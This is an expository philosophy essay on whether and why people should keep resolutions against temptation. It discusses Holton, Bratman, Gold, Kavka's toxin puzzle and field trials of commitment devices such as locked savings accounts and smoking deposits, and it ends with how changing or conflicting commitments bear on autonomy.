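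Thoma replies that the viewer at t₂ need not care how well her other time-slices do. If she cared enough, she would already prefer to stop. The argument must therefore be that each slice gains by cooperating, as the farmers do. If the slices are like separate people, the slice at t₂ never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a rest to find that his neighbor has harvested the rest of his field without asking. It might be kind of him to return the favor, but he wouldn't be failing to pursue his own ends if he didn't. If there is instead one person throughout, she has changed her mind. She is then like a farmer whose neighbor no longer wants the promised help, and it would be bizarre to force it on him.

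Thoma therefore presents a dilemma. If what the student cares about really changes at eight o'clock, Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments fail. If it stays the same, and her preference for television merely misrepresents it for a few hours, then she should study because studying serves what she cares about. In that case she doesn't need a theory of the best way to deliberate or of cooperation between selves, and she doesn't need a vote, since her slices would all agree.

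Thoma allows an exception for cases where what a person cares about may leave open which of several rankings she should have. Suppose the viewer's rankings at t₁ and t₂ both fit her underlying concerns. By moving between them, she ends up watching nothing, which both rankings place below watching one episode. A rule of sticking to one permissible ranking would prevent this. Sartre's young man is in a similar position, since he can reasonably stay with his mother or fight, but does badly if he keeps switching.

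A resolution may also be unnecessary when no single choice determines the outcome. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo can always surf the web for one more second without missing her deadline, even though she will miss it if she never stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that she needs only to pass up the momentarily better option often enough, not to stop at a time she chose in advance. The same could be true of a degree, because no single evening determines whether the student passes. But if she has no rule about which evenings to study, she still needs some way to tell when she has skipped too many.

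### Refusing to reconsider

Holton thinks a resolution can help by keeping a person from reconsidering what to do. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat the contrary inclinations a person expects to have. On his view, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution, and strength of will is reasonable persistence. He includes the word "reasonable" because persistence can be foolish. If someone resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water, and after one day her thirst is far worse than she imagined, she would be stubborn to continue.

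*How Temptation Works*, by Schwenkler, discusses Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to run every morning. When the alarm rings, the bed is warm and running seems much less worthwhile. If Homer thought it over, he would sensibly conclude, as things then looked to him, that he should stay in bed. Holton holds that it may still be rational for Homer to get up, provided he doesn't think it over.

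The answer depends on a distinction Holton (2009) draws in *Strength of Will* between two principles. On the weak principle, a person shouldn't form an intention if she believes that, when the time comes, she should reconsider and revise it. On the strong principle, she shouldn't form it if she believes that, were she to reconsider it, she should revise it. Homer's resolution violates the strong principle, but it satisfies the weak one if he has good reason not to reconsider, for instance because he knows that a warm bed distorts his judgment.

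Holton's account suits the student on evenings when she goes straight from work to her desk, but it helps her less once she is on the sofa comparing the two options. Gold points out in *Guard against temptation* (2021) that accounts like Holton's give a person no further means of keeping her resolution after she has reopened the question. Holton accepts that she would then be rational to change her mind. Gold adds that merely remembering a resolution can reveal that one's judgment has probably shifted, since people make resolutions for occasions when they expect such a shift.

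Holton also holds that a resolution combines an intention with a further intention not to let the first give way. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the further intention is just as open to temptation as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) explains that extra reasons for the further intention may not help either, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid.

Schwenkler describes a kind of temptation that doesn't involve reconsidering a decision. He decides to finish part of a paper by noon, then answers a few emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter and tidies his bibliography. At noon the paper is only a paragraph and a footnote longer. He never abandoned his decision, and each distraction seemed compatible with it. The student could likewise spend Tuesday evening sharpening pencils and watching just the news. Refusing to reconsider wouldn't help her,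 because she hasn't changed her mind. A more specific plan, such as starting chapter four at seven o'clock, might help, although Schwenkler doubts that narrow rules can replace judgment about what a larger goal requires.

### Reasoning as a team

Gold thinks the student can reconsider and still rationally study. Her account uses team reasoning, in which members of a group ask "What should we do?" before working out their own parts. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma who reasoned this way would see that neither should betray the other. Similarly, a time-slice can ask what the person should do over time and then do its part.

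This involves more than caring about other slices. Suppose the student needs 60 evenings of study to pass her exam but expects to manage only 40. One more evening would make no difference, so concern for her later selves gives her no reason to study tonight. But if she asks what all her slices should do, the answer may be that enough of them should study for her to pass, and studying tonight would be part of that.

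Gold answers Thoma's dilemma about cooperation by distinguishing a person from her time-slices. The slices may be separate, each with its own preferences, but they all belong to the same person. A later slice can identify with that person and act on what is best for her, so it need not defer to an earlier slice.

On this account, an intention passes instructions from an early slice, which works out the plan and stores it in memory, to later slices, which carry out their parts without repeating the work. The early slice can also allow for the chance that a later one won't follow the plan. Suppose that, for the person as a whole, watching one episode of a series is worth 10, watching none is worth 6 and watching two is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the slice at t₂ will identify with the person and so stop after one episode, starting the series is worth 10*p* on average. The early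 slice should therefore start only if *p* is above 0.6. Gold adds that remembering the plan may raise *p* by reminding the later slice that she is part of a longer life.

Gold doesn't claim that the slice must identify with the person. Instrumental rationality can't determine whether the student should reason as a slice or as a person, because it takes ends as given and the two have different ends. If she reasons as a slice, she can rationally watch television. To explain why she should do otherwise, Gold turns to Korsgaard's argument that a person has one life to lead and to Bratman's ideas about self-governance.

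The account also needs a way to establish what is best for the person. Combining the preferences of her slices would require weighting them again. If we instead look at what she has settled on, her plans largely determine what is best for her, and team reasoning explains how a slice could come to act on those plans.

### The end of governing one's life over time

Bratman's answer starts from a conflict within his theory. If the student studies while judging that television would be better, she acts against her present evaluation, so she doesn't clearly govern herself at eight o'clock. If she watches television, she departs from her plan, so she doesn't govern herself over the week. Yet using willpower seems to be a central example of governing oneself.

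She might try to change her evaluation to match those she makes at other times. But at eight o'clock she thinks those evaluations are mistaken, and this remedy would apply equally to someone who had never made a resolution. Bratman once suggested that the resolution might represent her better than her present evaluation does. He now thinks it is hard to explain why it would, if the resolution and the evaluation are the only elements involved.

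So Bratman adds a third element, an end, which is roughly something a person cares about for its own sake. He proposes that she cares about governing her own life over time. This end seems worth wanting, and it would help explain how people sometimes resist the constant temptations to drink more, put off work or abandon what they have begun. She might instead care about being steadfast, but Bratman worries that this would be a concern with mere mental tidiness, which doesn't seem worth wanting. Or she might want to keep her past efforts from having been in vain, but someone who made a resolution only this morning may have no such efforts.

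Bratman gives no numbers, but some may help to show how the end of governing one's life over time works. At eight o'clock, the student rates study at 3 and television at 7. Suppose this end matters enough to her to add 5 to study, because studying continues her plan. Study then scores 8, and her standpoint favors it. By studying, she governs herself both at that moment and over the week. She can also revise her evaluation, because it depends on what matters to her, and that includes this end. If the end adds only 2, study scores 5, which is still below television. In that case she may govern herself at eight o'clock, but not over the week.

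The end supports continuing only if the student is already carrying out a plan and her standpoint, including this end, would favor continuing. We can apply this condition as in the calculation, even though it sounds circular, by adding the end's support and checking whether that is enough. The end doesn't require her to govern herself as much as possible, which would give her a reason never to nap.

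One might object that the resolution has become another weight in a sum, which a good enough film would now outweigh. Bratman accepts that other ends can prevail, and this seems right, since otherwise nobody could reasonably abandon a plan. But the weight differs from a vote because it comes from something the student cares about now, rather than from what an earlier self wanted.

Thoma's dilemma also applies here. If the student still cares enough about self-governance at eight o'clock, her preference for television misrepresented her standpoint, and she has a straightforward reason to study. Bratman can agree, because this doesn't make the resolution redundant. Her concern for self-governance gives her a reason to study only because she had resolved to.

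### The toxin puzzle

The aim of self-governance could support sticking to too many earlier resolutions. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would be in your account in the morning, and you could keep it without drinking the toxin. You may not hire a hypnotist or make a side bet to give yourself the intention.

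Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the payment is for intending at midnight to drink it the next afternoon. By then, you have nothing to gain from drinking it. You know this at midnight, so it seems you can't form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person can. By Gauthier's test, someone who has adopted the plan should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

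Bratman also finds this hard to believe, but his theory seems to imply something similar. If you formed the intention to drink the toxin, drinking it would continue your plan, so the goal of self-governance might favor drinking it. He could say that avoiding illness matters more to you. But he allowed the same goal to outweigh the student's wish for television or a drinker's wish for more wine, and he sees no principled reason why the weights should always differ between these cases.

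He therefore considers how the person will see her choice when she looks back on it at "plan's end." Holton's lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide the resulting no-regret condition into two parts: she will be glad if she keeps to her resolution, and she will regret it if she doesn't.

| Case | If she follows through | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Studying on Tuesday evening | She is glad on Wednesday | She regrets it on Wednesday |
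| Drinking the toxin | She regrets a pointless illness | She has the money and no regret |

The student's resolution meets both parts, and the intention to drink the toxin meets neither. Bratman explains the difference by extending his comparison between carrying out a plan and acting together with others. When the student studies, her action fits both her earlier resolution and her later view of it. When someone drinks the toxin, her action fits her earlier intention but not how she will see it afterward.

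Hinchman points out that what the billionaire pays for makes the difference. If he paid you for drinking, you could form the intention at midnight and, when you saw the glass, remind yourself that you wouldn't regret going through with it. You can't remind yourself of this when he pays only for the intention.

A follower of Gauthier can correctly reply that Bratman's view costs you a million dollars. This shows that being able to commit yourself to a pointless act would sometimes be useful, but not that you would have a reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank.

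### Do later selves get a vote after all?

The regret condition makes the student's choice on Tuesday depend partly on how she will feel on Wednesday. Her Tuesday morning and Wednesday morning selves both favor study, so they may seem simply to have outvoted her Tuesday evening self.

The condition doesn't work like a vote, however. If the student had never resolved to study, her later regret would give her no reason of the kind Bratman describes, although an aggregator would still count it. The number of later selves doesn't matter either, since her answer on Wednesday is the same whether we treat that day as one slice or twenty-four. And the condition applies to a plan she already has, so her later selves can't use it to choose a plan for her.

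The no-regret condition could still give a person's later selves a veto. If someone who has resolved to study will certainly regret it, her resolution loses its support, whatever she thinks of it now. Bratman limits this by asking how she will later judge the decision given what she believed about the facts when she made it, so she can't condemn it merely with hindsight. He also allows exceptions. But if the condition depends on what she expects to feel, it still gives too much authority to changes in her attitude that she has no reason to respect. Hinchman mentions someone who has always expected to end up destitute and depressed, as his parents did, and to see no point in anything he tried. That expectation shouldn't prevent him from planning a career.

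The best reply is Hinchman's about the cult, that we should judge a plan from a perspective that continues the reasons for it, not by how a future self will actually feel. The student's feelings on Wednesday are evidence about whether her plan makes sense from that perspective, but they don't settle it. If she woke up regretting the evening only because she had a headache, her regret wouldn't count against the plan.

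This reply removes the veto but makes the condition easier to manipulate. A student who wants to watch television can tell herself that she won't mind on Wednesday. Schwenkler observes that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them happy, and that sometimes they are right. The student can guard against wishful thinking by considering how she felt after similar evenings. If she regretted the last five, she has good evidence that she would regret a sixth, and she can use it without giving her Wednesday self a vote.

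### Pain relief in labor

A pregnant woman reads about the options and resolves to give birth without an epidural, but during labor she asks for one. Thoma takes the case from Chrisoula Andreou and suggests that the woman's momentary preference may represent what she truly cares about better than her earlier resolution.

The case can have the same structure as the coffee break. Suppose that for months beforehand she wanted to avoid the epidural, and that a week later she will wish she had managed without it. Her request is the only dissenting preference, and it lasts a few hours, so a vote among her slices appears to favor the resolution. Bratman's regret condition appears to favor it too, since both of its parts are met. Yet most people would think she should have the epidural if she clearly asks for it.

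The woman in labor may have learned what the pain is like for her. She knew beforehand that labor would be painful, but perhaps not how painful, and Holton would say that she isn't weak-willed if it turns out to be far worse than she expected. But a woman having her third child may have known very well. Even then, the pain is a much weightier consideration than the student's boredom with chapter four. Bratman can say that her wish to stop the pain prevails over her aim of governing her life over time. He can also say that she is continuing a more general plan, such as having the baby safely and bearing what she can. But these answers depend on what is at stake for her, which we can't learn from the order of her preferences or the prospect of regret.

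Even if she should keep to her resolution, others may not be entitled to hold her to it. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* compares birth plans to Ulysses' instructions to his crew, because women make them knowing that labor may affect their ability to decide. It concludes that staff should respect such plans but give priority to a woman's clear choices during labor, despite her reduced capacity to make and communicate decisions. A midwife may remind her of what she wanted and ask whether she still wants it. If she clearly says she doesn't, the midwife shouldn't withhold the epidural on the grounds that she will be grateful next week.

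## Do people stand by the commitments they make?

The philosophical case for keeping a resolution assumes that the resolution shows where a person stands. Experiments can test part of this assumption. Psychologists and economists have asked thousands of people to make plans or offered them ways to restrict their later choices. The results bear on whether making a plan changes what people do, whether people choose to be bound when they can, and whether they later approve of having been bound. The answers can differ for the same person. A student might study every evening to avoid losing a deposit, and still wish afterward that she had never put the money down.

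### Plans with a cue

Psychologists have paid most attention to implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y." A student who resolves to study on weekday evenings still has to decide each evening when to begin, unless she also plans to open her textbook when it turns seven. Psychologists think such a plan makes the cue easier to notice and ties it to a response, so that the person starts with little further thought. This would help with temptation for the reason Holton gives, since the student would start reading before comparing it with watching television.

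*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of these plans and found benefits for people's thoughts, feelings and behavior. The plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

Plans had a modest average effect on behavior. Researchers measure the effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a summary of this research, gives a *d* of 0.27 for behavior and 0.36 for all outcomes together. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one. An earlier analysis of 94 tests found an overall effect of 0.65. Even 0.36 may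 be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. One correction for this leaves the overall figure almost unchanged at 0.35, but another reduces it to 0.15.

The Behavioral Scientist describes two field trials in which the effect of planning depended heavily on who made the plan. Sheeran and Orbell asked women at an English medical practice to specify when, where and how they would book a cervical screening appointment. Within three months, 92 percent of them attended, compared with 69 percent of women who made no such plan. The study included only 114 women, and nearly all of them already wanted to go. Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 primary. Callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 percent among those assigned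 to get these calls and 42.9 percent among those who got none. Callers failed to reach many people on their list, and the estimated effect on those they reached was 4.1 percentage points.

These studies address only the first of the three questions, by showing that a plan can help people do what they already want to do. The researchers proposed the planning exercise, nothing stopped anyone from ignoring the plan, and attendance records don't show whether a person was glad to have made it. We also can't infer from a plan's effect on behavior whether the plan reflects the person's own commitments, because a cue might work just as well for a plan she adopted to satisfy her father.

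### Who accepts a restriction?

Economists have studied commitment devices, arrangements that remove or penalize some of a person's later options. These differ from commitments in the sense used so far, because the student can have a firm policy of studying without any penalty for breaking it. Three trials in the Philippines offered people such devices with no financial advantage for accepting them.

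Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 current or former clients of a rural bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account where they would deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest forfeited theirs to charity.

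*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a study of 913 people in low-income areas. A bank's representatives helped them write savings plans for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and gave them ordinary savings accounts. The representatives then offered half of the participants an account with compulsory installments. Anyone who fell three installments behind lost a sum they had chosen when they signed, subject to a minimum. A quarter of the participants were instead offered a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the remaining quarter got no further offer.

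| Device | Accepted the offer | Followed through, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made any deposit after the first |
| Forfeited deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed the nicotine test |
| Compulsory installments (John) | 27% | 45% completed their plan |
| Locked savings (John) | 42% | 21% made any deposit after the first |

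So a substantial minority of people will restrict themselves for no reward. Standard decision theory has trouble explaining this, because someone who expects her preferences to stay the same gains nothing by removing options. Ashraf and colleagues had also asked people to choose between hypothetical payments, some smaller and sooner, others larger and later. Women who were impatient about immediate payments but patient about payments months away were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. The effect for men was small and not statistically significant.

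People who accept a commitment contract haven't always thought carefully about whether they want to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. A penalty for going doesn't help someone who fears she will skip the gym, so at least some of these people must have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or agreed without much thought. If the researchers had offered only the contracts to exercise more, everyone who accepted would have seemed determined to exercise and realistic about the risk of failing.

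Refusing is just as hard to interpret. A person may turn down a commitment device because she doesn't care about the goal, can manage without help, or doubts that the device would work. John found evidence for the last reason. Among people whose choices between payments showed a bias toward the present, those who reported stronger temptations were less likely to sign up for installments. They may have realized that a small penalty wouldn't stop them. So a student who won't bet on her resolution may still mean it.

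### Success for some, losses for others

On average, the devices changed behavior. After a year, clients whom Ashraf and colleagues had offered the locked account had added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings than clients who heard nothing from the bank. This was about 80 percent of what they had saved before, although the estimate is imprecise. Average savings did not differ statistically significantly between clients offered the locked account and a third group, whom representatives encouraged to save in ordinary accounts. However, clients offered the locked account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than this third group to have raised their savings by over a fifth, a result that a few large savers could not have produced alone.

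The offer to smokers raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points. A difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months, when no money depended on the result. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programs, reports in its summary of the trial that deposit collectors often visited some of the smokers, and that nobody knows how much of the effect came from those visits and how much from the money at stake.

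The smoking trial also shows that an offer can help on average even when most of the people who accept it fail. Out of 1,000 smokers who got the offer, about 110 accepted. About 37 of them passed the test, and 73 lost their deposits. The offer produced about 30 additional non-smokers, but more than twice as many people lost money on a commitment they didn't keep. Some of the 73 may have smoked less in the meantime, which a pass-or-fail test can't detect.

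John's installment savers were split in much the same way. Offering the installment account raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 for the locked account. Of the 114 people who opened one, 51 completed their plans and 63 defaulted, including 31 who lost everything they had put in.

Bad luck accounts for only some of these defaults. People who reported more emergencies were more likely to default, but the survey recorded emergencies at a rate of under 3 percent a week, while 31 percent of the savers stopped immediately after the opening deposit. John suggests that many savers chose penalties that were too weak. Suppose saving costs someone 100 today and brings a benefit of 120 later. If she counts later benefits at half their value when the time comes, saving feels like losing 100 to gain 60, so only a penalty of at least 40 will make her save. But if she expects to count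 later benefits at 70 percent, she thinks the benefit will feel worth 84 and a penalty of 16 will be enough. She chooses 20 to be safe, fails to save, and loses the 20, which she would have kept without the contract.

The survey supports this explanation. Four-fifths of the savers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. People with a bias toward the present who reported little temptation were especially likely to sign up and then default. They seem to have intended to keep the commitment but misjudged what that would take.

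Follow-through may be much better when the stakes are high and the targets are modest. In a trial by Kaur and colleagues that John reviews, data-entry workers could accept contracts that halved their pay on days they missed a target they had set themselves. They set cautious targets and met them 97 percent of the time.

Not all defaulters had changed their minds. Savers with less say over their household's money defaulted more often, perhaps because another family member objected to setting the installments aside. In the group with no device, participants added an average of only 27 pesos to their accounts, but 41 percent of them reported paying for what they had planned to save for. In Bratman's hierarchy of plans, many of them had dropped the plan to save at the bank but kept the larger plan it served.

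### Would they sign again?

Saving more money doesn't show that people were better off for having been bound. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, since a person who locks up her savings can't use them if she needs them sooner. Clients' choices once their accounts unlocked are some evidence of how they felt. By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured, and the clients left the money in 109 of them under a new restriction. Those with large balances passed up higher interest elsewhere to do so. But half of all the accounts contained only the 100-peso opening deposit, and someone with 100 pesos in an account may not have bothered to withdraw it.

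John's trial included a better test, in which the bank invited the installment savers to order the account for a second round once the savings period ended. Ordering didn't commit them financially, but it required a new savings plan and a lot of paperwork, which John included to discourage people from saying yes too easily. The percentages John reports correspond to the following numbers of people.

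| | Ordered again | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the plan | 33 | 18 | 51 |
| Defaulted | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| Total | 51 | 63 | 114 |

The same number of people ordered again as had completed their plans, but they were often different people. Nearly a third of the savers either completed their plans and didn't order again, or defaulted and ordered again. Some who completed their plans may have declined because they had already paid for the school fees or the roof and had nothing else to save for. Some who defaulted may have wanted another attempt with a larger penalty.

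We also can't tell from a refusal what the person has turned against. A defaulter who declines may still want to save and may be glad she tried, but regret agreeing to a penalty. This matters because Bratman's no-regret condition concerns the resolution, not the device. The student could regret both every evening she spent watching television and the contract that charged her for it. Her regret about the contract would count against the device but give her no reason to abandon the degree.

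Later endorsement can also depend on how the commitment came about. *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts* describes a trial with more than 4,000 people who wanted to commit to exercising. The researchers randomly encouraged each person to choose either a 20-week or an 8-week contract. People encouraged to choose longer contracts did so, were more likely to meet their goals, and were more likely to sign up again when the contract ended. These are good results, but the length of the commitment partly reflected someone else's suggestion. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, such encouragement can leave people worse off even when it changes their behavior as intended.

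### A commitment as evidence

In the installment trial, 45 percent of the people who opened the account would order it again. The figure was 65 percent among those who completed their plan and 29 percent among those who defaulted. Knowing whether someone completed her plan therefore makes it a good deal easier to predict whether she would order the account again than knowing only that she signed up, but considerable doubt remains. These figures are a rough guide, as they come from one savings product and probably understate how many people still endorsed the goal.

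People's statements may be even less reliable than their signatures when someone is waiting for an answer. In John's trial, 159 people signed up for installments while the bank's representative was with them, but 45 never paid the opening deposit due a week later. Some may have lacked the money, and others may have signed because it was easier than refusing. John also asked participants to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers to use over two years. About 82 percent said they would be tempted to use more of them in the first year than would be ideal, but only 22 percent expected to do so. John suspects that people found it less embarrassing to admit temptation than to admit they would give in, though overconfidence would produce the same answers.

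Accepting an offer is weaker evidence of commitment when the offer is free. In the smoking trial, the researchers also offered some smokers cards meant to help them resist cravings. J-PAL reports that over 99 percent accepted the cards, but a year later fewer than half remembered them and knew where they were, and about 5 percent said they still used them. The cards had no effect on quitting.

The trials count against treating a stated commitment as proof that a person has a policy of acting on it, because people also make commitments when they have misjudged an offer, overestimated themselves or wanted to be agreeable. But a commitment that a person fails to keep may still have been her own. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a saver who defaults after one deposit may sincerely have a policy of putting money aside but no effective way to follow it.

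Bratman's account suggests that how a person arranges the rest of her life around a plan, including when nobody is asking, is better evidence of her commitment than what she says. Suppose the student told a friend in September that she would study every weekday evening. By November, the friend can learn more from whether she has moved her shifts and turned down dinners than from how firmly she said it. If she has done neither, she hasn't necessarily given up the degree. He could ask whether she still means to study in the evenings, preferably on a day when she has nothing to gain by saying yes.

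## What happens when the commitments themselves conflict or change?

If the student tells her friend in November that she has given up the degree, he no longer has a plan to remind her of. Until now she has had one policy and a passing preference against it. But people also live by a policy for years and then replace it, so anyone who acts for them has to decide which policy to follow.

### Three policies in turn

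Suppose a woman's work, family and political campaigning compete for her time, and over nine years she adopts three policies in turn about which comes first, keeping each for three years. Each policy meets Bratman's conditions while she holds it, because it organizes her life and none of her other policies opposes it.

| Years | First priority | Second priority | Third priority |
|---|---|---|---|
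| 1 to 3 | Work (A) | Family (B) | Campaigning (C) |
| 4 to 6 | Family (B) | Campaigning (C) | Work (A) |
| 7 to 9 | Campaigning (C) | Work (A) | Family (B) |

If we let the policies vote on two priorities at a time, work beats family by 2 to 1, family beats campaigning by 2 to 1, and campaigning beats work by 2 to 1. The majorities form a cycle, as they can in an election with three candidates. Adding up scores doesn't help either, because all three priorities score 6 if a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1.

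Weighting each policy by how long she kept it would again be aggregation, with the policies as voters, and it often fails to break the cycle. If the policies lasted four, three and two years, work beats family by 6 to 3, family beats campaigning by 7 to 2, and campaigning still beats work by 5 to 4. The cycle disappears only if one policy lasted more than half the total time, and then that policy alone determines the ranking.

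How long someone held a view is also a doubtful guide to what they stand for. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes a permanently unconscious man who had long wanted his life extended no matter what but changed his mind last year. If his past wishes count in proportion to how long he held them, the view he abandoned outweighs the one that replaced it.

A planning theorist can reject a vote among the woman's three policies because she has given up the first two, so only the third is still a commitment. But this gives her present self full authority, just as following her first policy would give the person she was nine years ago authority over the rest of her life. Following the latest policy differs from following the latest preference, since wanting to watch television one evening is not a new policy. How much it differs depends on what it takes to replace a policy.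 If the student could replace her resolution at eight o'clock just by deciding to, it would not protect her against temptation. The planning theorist therefore needs to explain which changes of policy deserve respect, and can appeal to a broader plan that survives the change, to the person's reasons for changing, or to whether she will regret it.

### A broader plan that survives

Bratman's law student switches from criminal law to tort law but still pursues the same degree. Bratman says that if the student now has conclusive reason to switch, sticking with criminal law would be stubbornness, not self-governance. Both specialties were meant to serve the broader plan, so the student can ask which one serves it better.

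The woman with three policies may also have had a broader plan. If she always meant to give each part of her life a few years of priority, she has been following a single schedule, and her policies don't conflict. But she must have had this plan at the time, because almost any sequence of policies can look like a schedule in hindsight.

Pettigrew discusses a similar attempt to explain away changes of preference. Someone prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at 20, and the reverse at 90. We could say that she has wanted physical pleasure all along and only her body has changed. Pettigrew objects that this is hard to extend to someone who prefers a child-free life, adopts a child and then prefers being a parent, because it isn't clear what single underlying preference would explain both views. Broader plans face the same objection. A plan to live well would still hold after someone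 became a parent, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to become one. So this answer works when a person changes how she pursues something, but much less well when she changes what she pursues.

### Changing policy for a reason

Suppose the woman stopped putting work first because she saw what her absence was doing to her children. She now thinks her old policy was a mistake. Franklin-Hall argues that values involve judgments about what is good or worthwhile in one's life, so someone who changes her values must think she now has a better view of her reasons. Her old values resemble beliefs she has discarded. If we weigh them against her present values, we fail to treat either set as judgments.

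Aggregation faces a serious objection. If a scientist had accepted three theories for three years each, nobody would hold a vote among her past selves to find out what she thinks. Pettigrew agrees about beliefs but denies that values work the same way. If values are more like tastes than judgments, a later value replaces an earlier one without correcting it, and the earlier self may still have a complaint.

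The woman's earlier self would have rejected her present policy just as firmly as she now rejects the earlier one. One reason to favor her present policy is that she has had more time to learn. Franklin-Hall recognizes that this presumption fails if there is independent evidence that her judgment has worsened. He also thinks people usually need a good reason to revise values that have long shaped their lives, because living by a value creates further reasons to keep it. Someone who has spent twenty years in philosophy has friends, skills and unfinished work there that give her reason to stay, even if history would once have suited her equally well.

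This test is harder to apply to changes that come without a reason. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and express emotion through music. She has recently lost that ambition and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. If Blandine changed her mind after thinking about what music meant to her, we can treat her new commitment as a revision. But even if she can't explain the change, it would be odd to conclude that she should join the band. Her present commitment seems to count mainly because she has to live the life she chooses, and her old ambition would no longer motivate her to rehearse.

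The test also gives little help before a transformative choice, which leads to an experience that may change a person's core values. Suppose someone's policies favor her friends and the evening club she helps to run, but she expects to put a child first if she adopts. Franklin-Hall thinks a person who expects her later judgment to be better than her present one should try to judge that way now, and should disregard the later judgment if she expects it to be worse. But a prospective parent may have no grounds for expecting either. According to the philosopher L. A. Paul, people can learn some things about what being a parent is like for them only by becoming one. Even if she later accepts reasons for the change, she can't yet assess them as she will then.

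Aggregation has an advantage here because it gives weight to the parent who would have to live with the decision. A planning theorist can match this by recommending that a person adopt a policy of considering how her later self will value her life. Her present standpoint would then include that concern, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give her later self.

### Being glad either way

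Bratman's no-regret condition works well for the student, whose preference soon changes back. After a lasting change, a person looks back with her new values, and several of Pettigrew's cases show how this can make the condition misleading.

Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she plans to wait but abandons the plan, she will probably love the child she has and prefer having that child to any other. Bratman's condition requires that she would regret abandoning the plan, but she won't, even though waiting is clearly better.

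Cheragh has the opposite problem. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. So she can expect to regret following through on either plan. The prospective parent may be glad whatever she does, so she can't use expected regret to decide either.

These cases show that the condition can't settle which lasting commitments to adopt, but they don't refute Bratman, who allows exceptions to it. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) proposes a different counterexample to Bratman's account and connects the condition with self-trust. On that approach, Cheragh could ask whether she has reason to distrust her present judgment about the novel. She has some reason to distrust it, because her standards will rise, but she may think a book can be worth writing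 even if its author later outgrows it.

### Two commitments at once

Commitments can also clash without changing. Imagine the student fifteen years later, with a job and two children. She has policies of giving great weight both to her career and to being at home with her family. Most weeks she can follow both. Then her employer offers her a two-year job abroad, and her family can't come.

Suppose her career policy scores going at 9 and staying at 4, while her family policy scores going at 3 and staying at 8. If the two policies count equally, each option totals 12, and the slightest difference in the policies' weights would decide between them. She is in the same position as on Tuesday evening, except that the scores now come from two policies she endorses.

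None of the planning theorist's three answers clearly applies. The engineer hasn't revised anything, she may regret either choice, and a broader plan to be both a good mother and a good engineer only restates the conflict. She can go on caring about both her career and her family, but she can't rationally intend both to go and to stay, so she has to decide whether to go.

One way to decide between conflicting commitments is to examine how much thought is behind each. Franklin-Hall gives more authority to a person's more considered values. These are often her more general ones, but she may also have an idle picture of the good life that she has thought about less than her everyday concerns. If the student took her idea of a brilliant career from a magazine and has never examined it, her family policy represents her better.

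If she has considered both policies equally, she can make them more specific. They didn't cover two years abroad, just as her plan to study didn't specify where she would sit. She might decide to take any promotion that lets her live with her children. Nobody could have worked out this decision from her earlier policies. She has no settled standpoint on the job until she decides, and then she can plan around that standpoint.

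### Whose autonomy?

Pettigrew thinks changes of preference create a problem for theories of autonomy as well as theories of choice. Frankfurt's approach suggests that a person facing a transformative choice should consult her second-order preferences about which first-order preferences to have. This sometimes works, as it does for Pettigrew's character Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. So he has a reason to spend more time with her, even though he now thinks joking is a waste of time.

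Pettigrew objects that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Before adopting a child, someone may prefer to be a person who puts friends first, and afterward she may prefer to be a person who puts her child first. If she consults her second-order preferences, she still has to decide which set of them to use.

Self-governing policies have the same problem. A new parent wants to be with her child, but she also starts to treat the child's needs as decisive reasons and would defend doing so. Bratman's point that such policies support their own use helps explain how one policy can have authority at a given time, but here the earlier and later policies each support their own use.

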